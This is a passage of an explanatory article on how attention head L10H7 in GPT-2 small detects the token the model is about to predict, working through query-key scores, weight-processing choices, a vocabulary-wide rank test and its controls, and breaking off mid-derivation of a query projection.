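# How GPT-2 small's copy suppression head detects the token about to be predicted

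## What the head does and how attention queries and keys work

In copy suppression, some components of a language model lower the score of a word that the earlier layers rank highly and that already occurs in the text. The usual example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Most of the way through GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the leading candidate for the next word is " love". Attention head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7, counting layers and heads from 0) then attends back to " love" and lowers its score, so " war" becomes more likely.

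McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argued that this is the head's main role on ordinary text and not a quirk of a few phrases. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) published a revised version at the BlackboxNLP workshop, with the same headline figures. They define copy suppression by three steps:

1. **Prior copying.** Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text.
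2. **Attention.** The head attends from the current position back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. **Suppression.** The head writes directly to the model's output in a way that lowers the token's score.

Prior copying is easy to explain, because text repeats itself and many attention heads raise the score of whatever they attend to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads of this sort. Suppression is also fairly simple, as the weights show. The attention step is harder to explain. To attend to " love" and not to " fair" or " in", L10H7 needs some signal of which token the model is about to predict, and it has to get that signal from the position where the model is making the prediction.

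### From tokens to logits

GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Most word tokens include the space before the word, so the token here is " love", which is a different vocabulary entry from "love".

At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because layers can pass information to one another only through it. At any point, the stream is the sum of the token's embedding, a vector for its position, and the outputs of all earlier components at that position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Only the attention heads move information between positions.

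After the last layer the model turns the stream into a prediction. Each token T in the vocabulary has its own fixed direction, the unembedding vector W_U[T], and the dot product of the final stream with W_U[T] is the token's logit, its score as the next token. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which yields probabilities. (GPT-2 also rescales the stream before each read, a step that changes the vector's length and that matters little for the argument.)

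Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's contribution to a logit is a separate term that researchers can study alone. A head that adds a vector pointing against W_U[" love"] lowers the logit of " love". This raises the probability of " war" even if the head leaves the logit of " war" unchanged, because the probabilities must add up to one. For example, if these were the only two candidates and had invented logits of 14 and 13, the model would give " love" 73% and " war" 27%. Subtracting 2 from the logit of " love" would swap the percentages.

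The claim that earlier layers "lean to" a token rests on a technique called the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. Applied just before layer 10 at the position of " and", it gives " love" a high score. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows which information is present at a layer, which can differ from what the model uses. A researcher can read " love" off the stream with the unembedding matrix, but L10H7 has only its own weights, which aren't guaranteed to read the same direction.

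### Queries, keys and attention scores

An attention head works from one position at a time. The position that attends, and at which the model is making its prediction, is the destination; in the example it is " and". The positions it can attend to, which are the destination itself and everything before it, are the sources. For each source the head computes an attention score:

s = qᵀ W_QK k

Here q is the residual stream at the destination as it enters the head, k is the residual stream at the source, and W_QK is a 768-by-768 matrix fixed by training. Elhage and colleagues use "query" and "key" for two much shorter vectors, which the head gets by multiplying the stream by its matrices W_Q and W_K. The dot product of these vectors is the score, so W_QK equals W_Qᵀ W_K. McDougall and colleagues write q and k for the full inputs before that multiplication. We follow their convention here because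 we want to know what the head picks out of the full stream.

The score is linear in q, so if q is a sum of outputs from earlier components, the score splits into a sum with one term for each component. One can also project q onto a single direction and measure how much of the score remains. The short query vector has only 64 numbers, so W_QK discards most of the stream's 768 dimensions on the query side. As a result, information that the logit lens can read from the stream may have no effect on the head.

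GPT-2's heads also add a constant bias vector to the query and another to the key. McDougall and colleagues leave these out of the formula after checking that they change the token-matching results very little. The query bias still matters, because its dot product with the key adds a term to the attention score that depends only on the source. This term can't reflect which token the model is predicting, but it can raise the score of a particular source by default.

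That default matters because softmax turns the head's scores into positive weights that sum to one, even when no source matches the query. In practice, much of the weight goes to the first position in the text, where researchers usually place a special beginning-of-text token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 small on 300 short samples of prose, mathematics and code. Averaged over all 96 heads in layers 4 to 11, the first position received 0.563 of the attention from later positions. Setting the query biases to zero reduced this to 0.251. Blanking out the token at the first position left it at 0.561, so the effect depends on the position and hardly at all on the token there. L10H7 may be above or below these averages.

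Attention to the first position has almost no effect, because the head has almost nothing to copy from there. Elhage and colleagues call such a place a resting position. *The Self Hating Attention Head* describes a simple case in another GPT-2 head, L1H5, which attends from "cat" to "dog" or "horse" and falls back on the beginning of the text when there is no other word of the same category. Some evidence suggests that the resting position has a function. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested this in Mistral-7B, a larger model, by spreading the attention weight on such positions evenly over the 64 most recent positions. At the layers tested, this did more damage than deleting the head.

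So the query of L10H7 determines how much the head attends as well as where. In the same example, with invented scores of 4 for the beginning-of-text token, 1 for " love" and 0 for each of the five other tokens, softmax gives the beginning-of-text token 88% of the weight and " love" about 4%, and the head has almost no effect. If the score of " love" rises to 5, it gets 71%. McDougall and colleagues do not claim to explain precisely when, or how strongly, the head suppresses in different contexts.

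### What the head writes

Once the attention weights are set, the head multiplies the residual stream at each source by a second matrix, W_OV, scales the result by that source's weight, and adds the total to the stream at the destination. The destination's own stream, q, affects this output only through the weights. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record the attention weights, then again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of its sources.

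The suppression step therefore doesn't check whether " love" is the predicted token. The head lowers the score of more or less whatever it attends to, and if it attended to " fair", it would lower the score of " fair", so all the selectivity has to come from the query.

McDougall and colleagues tested directly on the weights whether the head suppresses whatever token it attends to. They represented the attended token by its effective embedding (the vector that identifies a token after the first layer) and computed how attending to that token alone would change the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Repeating this for all 50,257 tokens gives a square table with one column per attended token. If the head suppresses what it attends to, each token's effect on its own logit should be among the most negative numbers in its column. It was among the ten most negative for 84.70% of tokens, compared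 with about one token in five thousand expected by chance. For 98.86% of tokens, it was in the lowest 5% of the column.

The exceptions are mostly function words, such as " of", " the", " that" and " to". Suppressing these would make little sense, since an earlier "the" gives almost no information about whether "the" comes next.

Findings from the weights might not hold on real text, where the residual stream at a source position holds much more than the identity of one token. McDougall and colleagues therefore examined pairs of positions in OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, where L10H7 gave the source more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these pairs, the source token was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most. In 42% of pairs, the source was in the top ten but not first, and in nine out of ten of those cases the most suppressed token was a close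 variant of it: a plural, a different capitalisation, the same word without its leading space, or another form of the verb. The head therefore seems to suppress close variants of the source token as well as the token itself.

This behaviour is unusual. The table of head types in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) covers 36 heads of GPT-2 small and lists only L10H7 and L11H10 as negative heads, meaning heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens.

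### Behaviour on ordinary text

To see where L10H7 matters, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average over many texts, a method called mean ablation, and measured how much the model's loss increased. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

L10H7's output can go straight to the logits, or it can change what later components do. Ablating the direct route raised the loss by 0.0102, from a baseline of about 3.03, and ablating the indirect routes raised it by 0.0016. The head's effect is small, as one would expect from one head out of 144, and most of it is direct. The analysis of W_OV above covers this direct route, because it reads the head's output through the unembedding. About half of the indirect effect runs through L11H10. When L10H7 has already lowered a token's logit, L11H10 has less to suppress,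 so cutting the link between the two heads leads to too much suppression.

The head also makes the model less confident. GPT-2 small is overconfident on balance, and McDougall and colleagues write that removing the direct effect of L10H7 makes it underconfident. This seems inconsistent with their finding that the head reduces overconfidence, which is better supported because they measured the direction of the head's effect in two ways.

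For the copy suppression account itself, the central behavioural result comes from a sample of the completions in OpenWebText on which the head had the greatest effect. The researchers drew from the top 5%, which account for half of the total reduction in loss that the head brings about, and counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

1. Among the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at the input to L10H7, at least one already appeared in the text.
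2. That token, the source, was one of the two tokens in the text to which L10H7 attended most.
3. The source was among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three conditions. In one, the text is "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the incorrect continuation is a second " Adobe", and the true next token is " passwords". In another, the text is "cocaine and", the incorrect continuation is " cocaine", and the true next token is " alcohol".

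This is good evidence that the head follows the three steps where it helps most. But a sample of the head's greatest successes contains no completions where it does harm, and across the whole dataset these are almost as common as completions where it helps. A head with a different rule could also meet the conditions. If L10H7 simply attended to rare or prominent words in the text, whatever the model was predicting, those words would often be among the top ten predictions, because earlier layers often copy such words. The other two conditions would follow, since the head suppresses whatever it attends to. An ablation that keeps only the behaviour in the three-step account preserves 76.9% of the head's effect, which makes the account hard to dismiss, but this result doesn't show how the head detects the prediction either.

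For the head to detect that the model is about to predict " love", the residual stream at " and" must contain a signal for " love" that W_QK can read. The natural candidate is the part of q that lies along W_U[" love"]. Any component that directly raises the logit of " love" must write along that direction, so this signal is present whenever the model is about to predict " love". But a head that copies " love" forward also writes in other directions, so training could have fitted W_QK to the part along W_U[" love"], to the rest of the vector, or to both.

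## Choosing vectors to stand for a prediction and for a token in the text

A test of the weights alone uses no text, so there is no residual stream to supply q or k. To find out whether W_QK uses the part of the query along W_U[" love"], McDougall and colleagues had to choose one vector to represent "the model is predicting this token" and another to represent "this token is at this position". With both vectors for every token, the formula s = qᵀ W_QK k gives a 50,257 × 50,257 table, where each row holds the scores that one predicted token would give to every possible source token. If the head detects predictions, the highest score in the " love" row should be in the " love" column.

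A table like this covers rare tokens as thoroughly as common ones, and its matches can't be due to surrounding text. However, the result holds only for the vectors used to compute it, and a poor choice of vectors could hide a real match or create a false one.

### The predicted token

McDougall and colleagues used the unembedding vector W_U[T] for the query. A vector in this direction raises the logit of T more than any other vector of the same length. The logit lens also uses this direction, so the test on the weights has the same definition of "predicted" as the test on OpenWebText.

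Many other vectors would raise the logit of " love" as much as W_U[" love"] does, because adding anything orthogonal to W_U[" love"] leaves that logit unchanged. The model's components do write such orthogonal parts, and W_U[" love"] leaves them out. Averaging the residual streams at positions where the model predicts " love" would include them, but the average would also contain traces of the words that usually come before " love", and those words could cause a high score.

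Unembedding vectors also overlap. Where L10H7 suppressed some variant of the source token more than the source token itself, the average cosine similarity between the two tokens was 0.520 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). A query made from W_U[" prison"] is therefore partly a query for " prisons". The table counts only exact matches, so it misses some of the suppression the head performs on text. In one OpenWebText example, GPT-2 splits "Berkeley", written without a leading space, into "Ber" and "keley". The head suppresses " Berkeley" with "keley" as the source, which the table would count as a miss.

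### The token in the text

The obvious key vector for a token is its embedding, W_E[T]. The alternatives are MLP0(W_E[T]), the output of the first layer's MLP given only that embedding, and the sum of W_E[T] and MLP0(W_E[T]).

McDougall and colleagues chose the output of MLP0 and called it the effective embedding. They cite two earlier studies of how GPT-2 small performs particular tasks. Wang and colleagues (2023) studied sentences that end with one of two names, and Hanna and colleagues (2023) studied greater-than comparisons. Both found that when a later component depends on which token is at a position, the output of MLP0 often matters more than the embedding itself.

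The likely reason is that GPT-2's embeddings are tied, which means that the vector the model adds to the stream when it reads " love" is also the vector it uses to score " love" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with no layers and tied embeddings can't model pairs of adjacent words correctly. In such a model, the logit of B after A is the dot product of their embeddings, W_E[A] · W_E[B], which is also the logit of A after B. But in English, " Kong" follows " Hong" far more often than " Hong" follows " Kong". The model would also give every token a high score as its own successor, because the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length.

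An MLP such as MLP0 can break this symmetry by acting as a lookup table, replacing the embedding of " Hong" with a vector that later layers can use without treating it as a prediction of " Hong". McDougall and colleagues write only that tying "may change how it learns certain tasks", and they did not test whether tying causes this re-encoding.

The paper tested whether later layers still need the original embedding by running GPT-2 small on 3,000 OpenWebText documents and subtracting W_E from the stream just after MLP0 had added its output. The average loss over the first 1,024 positions of each document fell from 3.047 to 3.044. This change is about a third of the size of L10H7's own direct effect on the loss. It is too small to draw conclusions from, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. But the loss did not rise, so by the end of the first layer, whatever the rest of the model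 needs from the embedding is already available elsewhere in the stream.

This supports using MLP0(W_E) in general, but it's weaker evidence about L10H7's keys. The loss is an average over everything the model does, so one head's keys could get worse without changing the loss much. The layer-0 attention heads had also read the embedding before the subtraction, and their outputs, which stayed in the residual stream, may have preserved some of the token's identity.

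As a more direct check, McDougall and colleagues measured the head's own attention. They took the 5% of completions where L10H7 helped most and, in each, picked the two source tokens that received the most attention, excluding the beginning-of-text token. They then projected the key input at those positions onto the effective embedding and recomputed the attention. Attention to these tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09 and by at least 0.19 in the worst quarter of cases. The effective embedding therefore captures much of what the head reads from a source token but also misses a substantial part. Replacing it with the residual stream that layer 10 would receive if the token could attend only to itself and the beginning-of-text token reduced the median fall to 0.06, which suggests that the MLPs in layers 1 to 9 keep re-encoding the token.

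The paper uses the name "effective embedding" somewhat inconsistently. The main text and glossary define it as MLP0(W_E), but an appendix describes MLP0(W_E) as the effective embedding without W_E added, which makes the effective embedding the sum of the two. One figure lists the sum and the MLP output as separate options. According to the same appendix, the main token-matching result uses the MLP output alone. The choice of definition has little effect on this result, because with unembedding vectors as queries the correct source token has a median rank of 1 either way.

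### The risk from tied embeddings

Tying also makes it harder to interpret a match. GPT-2 small has duplicate token heads, such as L3H0, which attend from a token to earlier copies of the same token. This is much simpler than detecting predictions. The natural query for such a head is a vector for "the current token is " love"". In a tied model, the raw version of that vector is W_E[" love"], which is identical to W_U[" love"]. If both sides of the table used the shared matrix, any head whose W_QK gives high scores to pairs of similar vectors would look like a prediction detector.

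Using the effective embedding for the key helps, because the query and the key no longer come straight from the same matrix. But MLP0(W_E[" love"]) could still resemble W_E[" love"] closely enough for a head that looks for similar vectors to match them. McDougall and colleagues therefore built a second table with the effective embedding on both sides. Its query represents the token at the destination, in the form that later layers mostly use, and its key represents the same token at the source. A head that only looked for repeated tokens should do at least as well on this table as on the first, but L10H7 does much worse.

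Tied embeddings are also part of one of the paper's speculative theories of why negative heads form. If the embedding of the current token pushes the model to repeat that token, a suppressing head could learn to cancel the push. Function words fit this theory, because their unembedding vectors are shorter than average, so the push to repeat them is weak and L10H7 mostly doesn't suppress them. But McDougall and colleagues also found negative heads in models with untied embeddings, so the theory can't be the whole explanation. They suggest checking whether the head attends from each token to itself early in training.

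### How the software changes the weights

W_U and W_E are the same matrix in the weights that OpenAI released, but not in the weights that McDougall and colleagues analysed. They ran their experiments in TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, with all of its weight-rewriting options switched on. These options make the model's internal parts easier to analyse without changing its output probabilities.

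Most of the rewriting deals with LayerNorm, the rescaling step that GPT-2 applies each time a component reads the stream. The library's developers work through the algebra in TransformerLens' *further comments*. LayerNorm takes a vector x of 768 numbers and does four things:

1. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers from each of them.
2. It divides by their standard deviation, which gives the vector a length of √768.
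3. It multiplies each number by its own learned scale, w.
4. It adds a learned constant vector, b.

The division is the only step a fixed matrix can't reproduce, because the divisor depends on x. The library moves the scale and the constant into the next matrix. This is called folding. For the unembedding, the dot product of w ⊙ x with W_U[T] equals the dot product of x with w ⊙ W_U[T], where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The folded version of W_U[T] is therefore w ⊙ W_U[T].

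The library then centres the matrices. LayerNorm's first step makes the 768 numbers average zero, so subtracting the mean of each token's entries from a matrix that reads from the stream doesn't change the logits. The same is true for matrices that write to the stream, such as W_E. The library also subtracts the average unembedding vector over the whole vocabulary from each token's unembedding vector. This shifts all logits at a position by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output.

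Writing c(·) for the subtraction of a vector's own mean, the two processed vectors for a token T are:

- **Unembedding:** c(w ⊙ W_E[T]), minus the vocabulary average of these vectors
- **Embedding:** c(W_E[T])

A token's embedding and its folded unembedding come from the same row of the same matrix but point in different directions. With three invented numbers in place of 768, multiplying an embedding of (2, 2, −4) entry by entry by a scale of (1, 2, 1.5) would give a folded unembedding of (2, 4, −6), even before subtracting the vocabulary average.

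When L10H7's keys are effective embeddings, replacing the processed W_U with the processed W_E as the query worsens the median rank of the correct source token from 1 to above 60. So the head's weights distinguish the direction that scores a token from the direction that introduces it. The paper doesn't report whether the scaling or the subtraction of the average accounts for this.

Subtracting the average unembedding vector can change which source token comes first in a row. The average doesn't depend on which token the model is predicting, but its product with W_QK raises or lowers each source token's score by an amount that is the same in every row. Two descriptions of GPT-2 small that assign identical probabilities to every text can therefore produce different tables if the average is left in. Subtracting it is reasonable because it removes the part of the query that all predictions share,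 but the model's outputs don't require it.

Anyone repeating the experiment today has to turn this processing on. Earlier versions of TransformerLens applied it by default, but version 3 introduced a new way of loading models that keeps the original weights. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old behaviour. Without this call, the "unembedding" query would be the raw embedding.

### Length and bias

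After folding, the only part of LayerNorm left is the division that gives every vector the same length. McDougall and colleagues imitate this division by scaling every query and key vector to length √768, about 27.7.

Scaling the query vectors doesn't change the ranking, because a query's length multiplies its whole row of scores by the same positive number. Scaling the key vectors does affect the ranking, because keys differ in length from one source token to another. Without scaling, tokens with long vectors would get scores of large magnitude in every row, whether or not they matched.

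The scaling exaggerates the scores. In a real run, LayerNorm rescales the whole stream, and only part of the stream lies along W_U[" love"]. If that part had a length of 5 after rescaling (an invented figure), it would contribute 5/27.7, or 18%, of the score in the table. *Further comments* advises that one can usually treat the rescaling factor as a constant, but should be careful when the part under study makes up a large share of the stream. The table can show which source token the prediction favours, but not whether the score would be high enough to draw attention away from the beginning of the text.

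The other simplification is to leave out the head's bias vectors, b_Q and b_K. Written out in full, the score is:

(W_Q q + b_Q) · (W_K k + b_K) = qᵀ W_QK k + b_Q · W_K k + b_K · W_Q q + b_Q · b_K

The last two terms are the same for every source, so softmax cancels them. The remaining bias term, b_Q · W_K k, favors particular sources regardless of the query. McDougall and colleagues found that putting the biases back barely changed the token matching.

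### What the table leaves out

Neither vector contains a position, so the test can't reveal whether L10H7 prefers a recent " love" to one 500 tokens back.

The key also contains no context. In a normal run, MLP0 receives the token's embedding, its position vector and the output of the layer-0 attention heads. Nine more layers then add to the stream before L10H7 reads it, so the key for " love" may contain information about "fair in", or about whether " love" has occurred before. The fall in attention when McDougall and colleagues reduced the key to its effective embedding includes the effect of losing this context.

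Finally, each query in the table represents a prediction of a single token. A real stream at " and" gives some support to " love", " war" and many other tokens, and also holds information about the current token and the sentence. Because the score is linear in q, the contributions of several predictions add up once the length of q is fixed, so W_U[" war"] could raise or lower the score of " love" as a source. The table's off-diagonal entries contain these cross-effects, but ranking the diagonal entries shows only that each token is its own best match. Tests on real text are needed to show whether that match still determines where the head attends when the stream also contains a dozen candidates and other information.

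## Testing the match from the weights alone

Once every prediction and every token in the text has its own vector, the test needs only a matrix product and a count. McDougall and colleagues form the matrix

M = W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E)

Here the unembedding vectors are the rows of W_U, and the effective embeddings are the columns of MLP0(W_E). Elhage and colleagues had earlier worked out tables of this kind for one-layer models, with the token embedding on both sides. The procedure for L10H7 has five steps:

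1. Take the unembedding vector of every token and scale it to length √768.
2. Run every token's embedding through the first MLP and scale the output to the same length.
3. Multiply out M. The entry in row T and column S is the score L10H7 would give to source token S if its query contained a prediction of T and nothing else.
4. In each row, find the diagonal entry, where S and T are the same token, and count how many entries in the row are larger. The rank of the diagonal entry is that count plus one, so rank 1 is the best and rank 50,257 the worst.
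5. Tally the 50,257 ranks.

M has about 2.5 billion entries, but a computer can calculate M in batches of rows without storing it all at once, because each entry is the dot product of two 64-number vectors. If a token's two vectors were unrelated, the median rank of a token in its own row would be about 25,000, and only about one token would rank first.

The ranking runs along rows because softmax compares the scores of different sources for one query. Adding 10 to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a token with a diagonal entry of 12 doesn't necessarily get more attention than a token with a diagonal entry of 3. Elhage and colleagues warned that scores from different query vectors aren't comparable and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them, a problem that ranking within a row avoids.

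Ranking a token against the whole vocabulary is also a stricter test than ranking it against the tokens in a real text. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a token with rank 5 would fail to rank first only in texts that contain one of the four tokens ahead of it.

Elhage and colleagues instead summarised their tables with eigenvalues, which measure whether a matrix maps tokens to themselves on average. They pointed out that a matrix can pass this test even if it does the opposite for some tokens. Counting ranks treats each token separately, so a few very strong matches can't hide thousands of failures. The web app described in *All's Fair in Love and Love* (McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, 2023) shows which tokens the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. This amounts to one row of M sorted from highest to lowest.

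### An invented example with three tokens

In this example with invented figures, the vocabulary has three tokens, the residual stream has two dimensions, and every vector has length 1.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Effective embedding |
|---|---|---|
| " love" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| " war" | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| " fair" | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

Let W_QK swap the two numbers of a source vector and multiply them by 5. The effective embeddings then become (5, 0) for " love", (0, 5) for " war" and (−3, −4) for " fair". The dot products of these with the unembedding vector of " love", (1, 0), are 5, 0 and −3, which make up the first row of M. The other rows follow in the same way:

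| Predicted token | " love" in text | " war" in text | " fair" in text | Rank of diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " love" | 5 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| " war" | 3 | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| " fair" | 4 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

Two of the three diagonal entries are the largest in their rows, so the headline figure for this head would be 67% and the median rank would be 1.

Suppose a text contains each token once. If the model is predicting " love", softmax turns the scores 5, 0 and −3 into attention weights of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03%. If it is predicting " war", the weights are 27% for " love", 73% for " war" and almost nothing for " fair". Both predictions have rank 1, but the head attends much more sharply to " love" because its score of 5 is 5 points above the next highest, while the score of 4 for " war" is only 1 point above. If the model is predicting " fair", 98% of the weight goes to " love", and the head would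 suppress the wrong word.

The two vectors for " love" are at right angles to each other, so similarity alone can't match them. The match comes from W_QK, which maps one to the other.

### The result for L10H7

In L10H7, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens, or about 48,100 of the 50,257.

This is strong evidence against one rival account, that the head attends to rare or prominent words regardless of what the model is predicting. If the score depended only on the source token, every row of M would rank the tokens in the same order, and only one token could rank first in its own row. The W_QK score clearly depends on which unembedding vector is in the query.

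The query bias complicates this slightly because it favours the same sources whatever the prediction. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues put the biases back and found that only the counts for ranks 1 and 2 changed, and by very little. But they used full-length queries. In a real run, the part of the query along W_U[" love"] is shorter and contributes less to the score, while the bias contributes the same amount. The bias therefore matters more on real text than this check suggests.

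The 95.72% figure is the share of tokens whose own score is the highest. The paper's overview of its results describes this more strongly, as the head attending to the predicted token across 95.72% of the vocabulary, but the experiment had no text and no softmax, so it did not measure attention.

The 95.72% figure is also a share of the vocabulary, so " the" counts the same as a fragment such as "keley". McDougall and colleagues don't list the roughly 2,150 tokens that fail this test. Function words make up around half of ordinary English text, so if many of the failures are function words, as in the suppression test, the match holds at far fewer than 95.72% of positions. That would affect the head little, since it mostly doesn't suppress function words anyway.

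The row for " prison" also has columns for close variants such as " prisons", "prison" and " Prison", and " prison" comes first only if it scores higher than all of them. So W_QK usually scores a token above its variants, even though on real text the head often suppresses the variants too. This could happen if the variants score almost as high as the token itself, because a query for " prison" would then still draw attention to " prisons" in a text that didn't contain " prison". The published ranks don't show how close the scores are.

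### The control for tied embeddings

The control, with effective embeddings on both sides of the table, tests whether tied embeddings alone could produce this match.

The three-token example shows how it separates a head that detects predictions from one that looks for repeated tokens. Compare the head above with a second invented head, whose W_QK multiplies source vectors by 5 without swapping the numbers, so that it gives the highest scores to sources similar to the query. The ranks of the diagonal for " love", " war" and " fair" come out as follows:

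| Invented head | Unembedding vectors as queries | Effective embeddings as queries |
|---|---|---|
| Matches predictions | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Matches identical tokens | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

When effective embeddings are used for both the query and the key, a head that matches identical tokens compares each vector with itself, and no other vector of the same length can score higher. If L10H7 were such a head, its ranks would have stayed the same or improved.

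The ranks got much worse in the control. The paper calls them "much smaller", but the rank numbers are larger. McDougall and colleagues concluded that W_QK in L10H7 is "not merely" a matrix for matching identical tokens.

A table like this doesn't always have a strong diagonal, even when the queries and keys are the same vectors. *The Self Hating Attention Head* built one for L1H5, an early head in the same model, using the sum of W_E and MLP0(W_E) as both query and key. The diagonal scores were low. For "red", the highest-scoring tokens were versions of "green", "blue", "yellow" and "white". The average score was highest for pairs of vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and lower for identical vectors. The strong diagonal in L10H7 is therefore learned, not a by-product of building the table from embeddings.

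### Other pairings and other heads

An appendix to the 2024 paper repeats the test with several queries and keys, for both the copy suppression head and the duplicate token head L3H0, and gives the median rank of the diagonal for each pairing. The keys are the raw embedding W_E, MLP0(W_E), and their sum. The queries are W_U and two representations of the current token, W_E and W_E + MLP0(W_E). The two current-token queries gave similar results, so the table below combines them and shows the range.

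| Head | Query | Key: W_E | Key: W_E + MLP0(W_E) | Key: MLP0(W_E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Predicted token (W_U) | 166 | 1 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Current token (W_E or sum) | 4,005–4,171 | 64–78 | 65–79 |
| L3H0 | Predicted token (W_U) | 3,491 | 1,910 | 1,937 |
| L3H0 | Current token (W_E or sum) | 8,050–8,163 | 2 | 2 |

The figures for L10H7 include the head's biases. The control in the main text used MLP0(W_E) alone as the query. These pairings don't include that query, and the sum is the nearest equivalent to it.

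With either of the last two keys, L10H7 gives the right source a median rank of 1 when the query is the predicted token, and between 64 and 79 when the query is the current token. L3H0 does the opposite, with a median rank of 2 for the current token and about 1,900 for the predicted token. L3H0's result shows that the current-token queries can reveal a head that attends to repeats, so L10H7's worse ranks with them can't be explained by the queries being poor for any head.

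The separation is much cleaner for L3H0, however. A median rank of 79 out of 50,257 is still in the top 0.2%, so L10H7 also responds to copies of the current token, though less precisely than to copies of the predicted one. Some of this probably comes from weight tying. In real text, the residual stream at " and" contains information about the token " and" as well as the prediction of " love". If " and" also appears earlier in the text, the information about the current token could draw some attention to that earlier copy, though median ranks can't show how much.

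Keys made from the raw embedding do badly throughout. Even L3H0, whose purpose is to find repeated tokens, gets a median of about 8,000 when the query is an embedding and the key is the raw embedding. It succeeds when the key includes the output of MLP0. This supports using the effective embedding as the key. It also weakens the simplest version of the worry about tying, in which a head compares the shared matrix with itself, because neither head does well on that comparison.

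With raw embeddings as keys (the W_E column), L10H7 gets a median rank of 166 when the query is W_U, against about 4,000 with current-token queries. So W_U is the better query for this head whichever key one chooses.

McDougall and colleagues also tested name mover heads, which Wang and colleagues found in their study of sentences with two names. These heads attend to a name earlier in the sentence and raise its score. Although they copy words, their weights match tokens only weakly. Across all the pairings of queries and keys, the best median rank for any name mover was 561, which is better than chance but far from the values for L10H7 or L3H0. McDougall and colleagues report that most other heads in the model also resemble neither L10H7 nor the duplicate token heads. A head can therefore copy words without choosing them by either of the two matches tested here. A strong diagonal with W_U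 as the query is unusual enough to serve as a signature, and the 2023 version of the paper also used it to search GPT-2 Medium.

### How much the ranks can show

M shows a preference across the whole vocabulary without relying on favourable texts, and the control and L3H0 rule out the obvious way this could arise by accident. But ranks don't measure the size of the scores, which attention depends on.

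If 1,023 other tokens in a text all had the same score, " love" would need a score about 6.9 higher (the natural logarithm of 1,023) to get half of the attention. With a lead of only 0.01, it would still have rank 1 but would get about 0.1% of the attention, hardly more than any other token. A head could have rank 1 everywhere on the diagonal and still attend almost evenly to everything. McDougall and colleagues report only ranks, not leads, so their test doesn't show how sharply W_QK separates " love" from the rest.

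The size of the score also depends on how much of the query's length comes from the prediction. If W_U[" love"] makes up 18% of the query's length in the three-token example, and the rest of the query adds nothing to any score, the scores 5, 0 and −3 shrink to 0.9, 0 and −0.54. The ranks don't change, but the attention to " love" falls from 99.3% to 61%. If we also include a beginning-of-text token with an invented score of 4, " love" gets about 4%.

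M contains a column for the beginning-of-text token, but it can't reliably show whether " love" would get more attention than that token, because the key in the column represents only the token's identity. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's attention to the first position hardly depends on which token is there, so the column must leave out most of what makes the real key at that position attract attention. A token could have rank 1 in M and still get less attention than the first position in almost every text.

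The ranks also can't show whether W_U[T] is the best query for finding T. With W_U, L10H7 already reaches rank 1, the best possible, for almost every token, so a query that gave the right source an even higher score would look no better in this test. For instance, W_QK might respond more strongly to one of the other directions that components write in when they predict " love". The fall from rank 1 to rank 65 when an embedding replaces W_U as the query rules out only the embedding as a better query.

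Finally, the diagonal shows that a token's query and key match, but not which features make them match. A query for " love" could match its key through a code specific to that word, or through a combination of broader features, such as being a noun, being about emotion and beginning with a space, that no other token fits as well. Both would give the same ranks, but on text the broader features would also draw attention to related words when " love" was absent. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, argue that researchers still lack tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token. Their method splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts, and a head's score is high when the features of a query and a key line up within those parts. A decomposition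 like this for L10H7 would show whether the match on " love" depends on one feature or many.

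## Testing the query on ordinary text by keeping only the predicted token's direction

The table M uses idealised inputs. To test how well its match holds on real text, McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on OpenWebText and kept only the part of the head's query input that lies along the predicted token's direction. If the head uses only that part, its attention should barely change.

The result surprised the researchers. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they write that they had long been convinced that the unembedding vector was the main query input, because all their experiments had suggested it. They changed their minds only after projecting the query.

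### How the projection works

Projecting a vector onto a direction keeps the part along that direction and deletes everything at right angles to it. If u is W_U[T] divided by its own length, the query splits into two parts:

q = (q · u) u + q⊥

The first term is the part along the unembedding vector of T, and q⊥ is the perpendicular component. Because the attention score is linear in q, it splits in the same way:

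s = (q · u) uᵀ W_QK k + q⊥ᵀ W_QK k

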